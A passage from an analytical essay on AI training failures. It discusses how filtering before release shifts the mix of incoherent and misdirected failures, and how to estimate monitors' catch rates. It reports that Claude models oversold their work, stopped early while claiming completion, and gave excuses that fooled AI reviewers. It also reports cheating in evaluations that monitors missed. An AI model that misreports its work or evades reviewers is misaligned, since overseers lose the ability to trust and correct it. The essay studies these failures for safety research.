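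These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave. The reports are also unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that quietly skipped a test. None of the listed categories covers gibberish or repetition loops, so the collection can't be used to compare incoherent with misdirected failures.

### Seeking apparent success without one goal

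The cheating figures don't show whether a model has one unintended goal or many separate bad habits. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes something in between. It describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work, playing down problems, and stopping early while reporting that they had finished.

The post calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the models try to look as if they have done well across many kinds of task. The author thinks that much, and perhaps most, of the behaviour comes from a mixture of drives that earned reward in training. On this view, the models have no single coherent idea of apparent success and no plan to sabotage anyone's work.

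The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience, with impressions from other users. The author often gave agents very hard tasks and left them to work alone for long periods, and says this probably made the problems more common or more visible. The post is therefore much better evidence of what the behaviour looks like than of how often it occurs.

The errors in the post mostly exaggerate progress, and the parts that the models skipped were usually difficult ones whose absence nobody would notice at once. This doesn't look like incoherent failure, because a model that had simply lost track of its work would sometimes understate its progress too.

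Some of this behaviour looks like habit. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it could handle at once. Earlier training might have penalised answers that ran out of room, so the model could have learned to finish early without any goal of misleading anyone.

The excuses are harder to explain as incoherence. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models would leave it for future work, call it a known limitation, or blame time limits that didn't exist. The reviewer often accepted these reasons, so different excuses all let unfinished work pass as finished. One would expect this kind of adjustment from competent misdirected behaviour.

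On the other hand, the models typically admitted the omission immediately when the author asked whether they had completed all the instructions. A model determined to appear successful should have denied it at least some of the time. (It might also have learned that users can check the answer to a direct question, so this evidence isn't decisive.)

The three-way classification can cover all these cases if we apply it to each behaviour instead of the whole model. In the same model, stopping at a certain length can be a systematic failure without a goal, and tailoring excuses to a reviewer can be competent misdirected behaviour. The definition requires consistent pursuit of an outcome, which several drives can produce together even if the model has no single representation of that outcome.

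Researchers could make the classification firmer by giving a model the same task several times and changing which parts the reviewer can check. If the model skips whatever the reviewer can't check, it is responding to the prospect of detection. If it skips the same parts every time, a habit is more likely. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking in a related way, by giving models contrasting beliefs.

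Anthropic's assessment is similar on the central point, even though the Redwood post criticises the company for making its models sound better aligned than they seem in use. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. The agreement between a developer and one of its critics is some evidence for this view, but neither judgement rests on a test that could rule out a coherent goal concealed by the model.

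The Redwood post argues that even without a single goal, stronger versions of the same behaviour could be catastrophic, because models might learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods and tamper with whatever people later use to judge them. It also gives a probability of about 70% that the specific problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and expects them to last longest on work that experts find hard to check. The low cheating rates Gray Swan found in recent Claude models fit that forecast but don't test it well, because its scenarios don't measure whether a model exaggerates the quality of an essay or a research plan.

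### How filtering changes the mixture

Developers test models before release and repair or discard many that fail. If some kinds of failure are easier to notice than others, they will make up a smaller share of the failures in released models. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how large this effect could be.

Suppose a developer starts 100 training runs. Thirty fail incoherently, and the developer catches 99% of those. Five produce competent misdirected behaviour, and the developer catches 40% of those. Incoherent runs make up 30 of the 35 failures, or 86%. On average, the developer misses and releases 0.3 incoherent runs and 3 misdirected ones, so incoherent runs make up 9% of the released failures.

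If $I$ and $M$ are the numbers of incoherent and misdirected runs, and $c_I$ and $c_M$ are the shares that the developer catches, the ratio after release is

$$\frac{I_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{after}}} = \frac{I}{M}\times\frac{1-c_I}{1-c_M} = \frac{30}{5}\times\frac{0.01}{0.60} = 0.1$$

There were initially six times as many incoherent failures as misdirected ones, but the misdirected ones were 60 times as likely to escape detection. The result depends heavily on the catch rates, as the next table shows for the same 35 failures.

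| Incoherent runs caught | Misdirected runs caught | Incoherent runs left | Misdirected runs left | Incoherent share after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 0.3 | 3 | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 90% | 40% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 6 | 3 | 67% |

The argument is arithmetically sound, and it is a good reason not to judge training by released models alone. But someone who spends their time repairing collapsed runs may make the opposite mistake and underestimate how often training produces misdirected behaviour, because that behaviour doesn't trigger an alarm on the dashboard.

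Filtering might also affect which misdirected models remain. Redwood Research points out that companies favour training methods whose models behave well in use. This selection fixes the problem if it removes the bad motives, but it can also favour models that exploit the scoring in training and behave well elsewhere. In the invented example, the catch rate for such models would be below 40%.

### Evidence about real catch rates

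The assumption that incoherent runs are easy to catch is plausible for severe cases, since a loss of 18 or a page of gibberish is hard to miss. Milder incoherence, such as a loop in one answer out of ten, can easily get through a short test. All six K2-Horizon models reached release despite the spikes in their logs, which is evidence that the team could repair obvious failures but doesn't establish the 99% figure.

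There are several reports of missed cases of misdirected behaviour. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the security incidents. It also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The first search for security incidents missed the fourth one because Claude never examined the transcripts that contained it.

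These cases show that the catch rate is below 100%, but they aren't enough to estimate it. Three of the four known security incidents turned up in the first search, but that 75% isn't the share of misdirected training runs that a developer would stop before release. It excludes any incidents that Anthropic never found, and the incidents were events during tests, not training runs.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. In the AISI tests, models did not always admit breaking the rules, and examining their written reasoning also missed some cheating. Redwood Research reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss a cheat if nobody tells them what kind to look for. A persuasive account of the work sometimes fooled even reviewers who had been told.

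Missed cases also make published cheating rates too low. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat its software found in past agent evaluations, but it warns that the software may have missed others. If a detector raised no false alarms and found 40% of cheats, a measured rate of 8% would mean a true rate of 20%.

One way to measure the catch rate is to plant opportunities to cheat that always leave a trace when used. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds such opportunities into command-line tasks, so software can detect the cheating without a person's or a language model's judgement. A developer could run its ordinary monitoring on the same attempts and count how many of the known cheats it catches. Planted hacks may be easier to recognise than unanticipated ones, so this would probably overestimate the catch rate.

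Two checks of the same transcripts can also give a rough estimate of how many cheats both missed. Suppose one check finds 20 cheats, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second check found half of the cheats the first one found. If it also found half of all the cheats, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so both checks missed about five. This estimate will be too low if both checks tend to miss the same subtle cases, which is likely when they use similar language models.

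### Incoherent failures after release

In the filtering example, each run has one kind of failure, and the developer either stops the run or releases the model. Real models can have several kinds at once. A developer wouldn't discard a useful model because it occasionally gets stuck repeating text or contradicts itself, so mild incoherent failures can remain in nearly every model.

To continue with invented numbers, suppose the 65 sound runs and the 3 undetected misdirected ones all become released models. Each of these 68 models fails incoherently on 2% of tasks, and the 3 misdirected ones also cheat on 20%. If every model performs 100 tasks, together they produce 136 incoherent failures and 60 instances of cheating. Incoherent failures would make up 69% of these 196 failures, even though most of the runs that should have been stopped were misdirected.

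Deployment can add more incoherent failures. The serving faults that made Claude produce stray Thai and Chinese characters appeared in models that Anthropic had already released, so no check on the training run could have caught them. Long tasks also give a sound model more opportunities to fail, and in the error-incoherence experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer.

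The counts are still a poor measure of harm. Sixty cheats that users never notice could matter more than 136 obviously broken answers that users request again. A developer deciding what to fix would need to weight each failure by its likely consequences, including how long it would go undetected.

### What a general base rate would require

The published evidence is a poor basis for estimating one overall frequency. Verma describes the public record of this kind of training as "the small fraction of runs that worked". Estimating a base rate would also require data on abandoned runs, from developers with different methods and budgets, and a rule for counting runs that failed and recovered, as the largest K2-Horizon run did many times.

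All the sources would then need to classify cases the same way. Gray Swan counts careless destruction as cheating, AISI counts guessed answers, and the K2 Team's judge looked for reward hacking only among successful attempts. Pooling these figures would mix different behaviours as well as different opportunities to misbehave. Even under Gray Swan's single definition, the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so an average over all models would predict any one model's behaviour very badly.

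A single developer could get a much more useful estimate for its own training by recording every run at launch and keeping abandoned runs in the count. Reviewers would classify a random sample of outputs from each run without knowing the run's reward, and retest doubtful cases under changed conditions. The developer would also plant known faults in a few small runs to measure how many its normal checks miss. It could then publish a separate rate for each of the three kinds of failure, along with the number of runs and the share of planted faults its checks caught.
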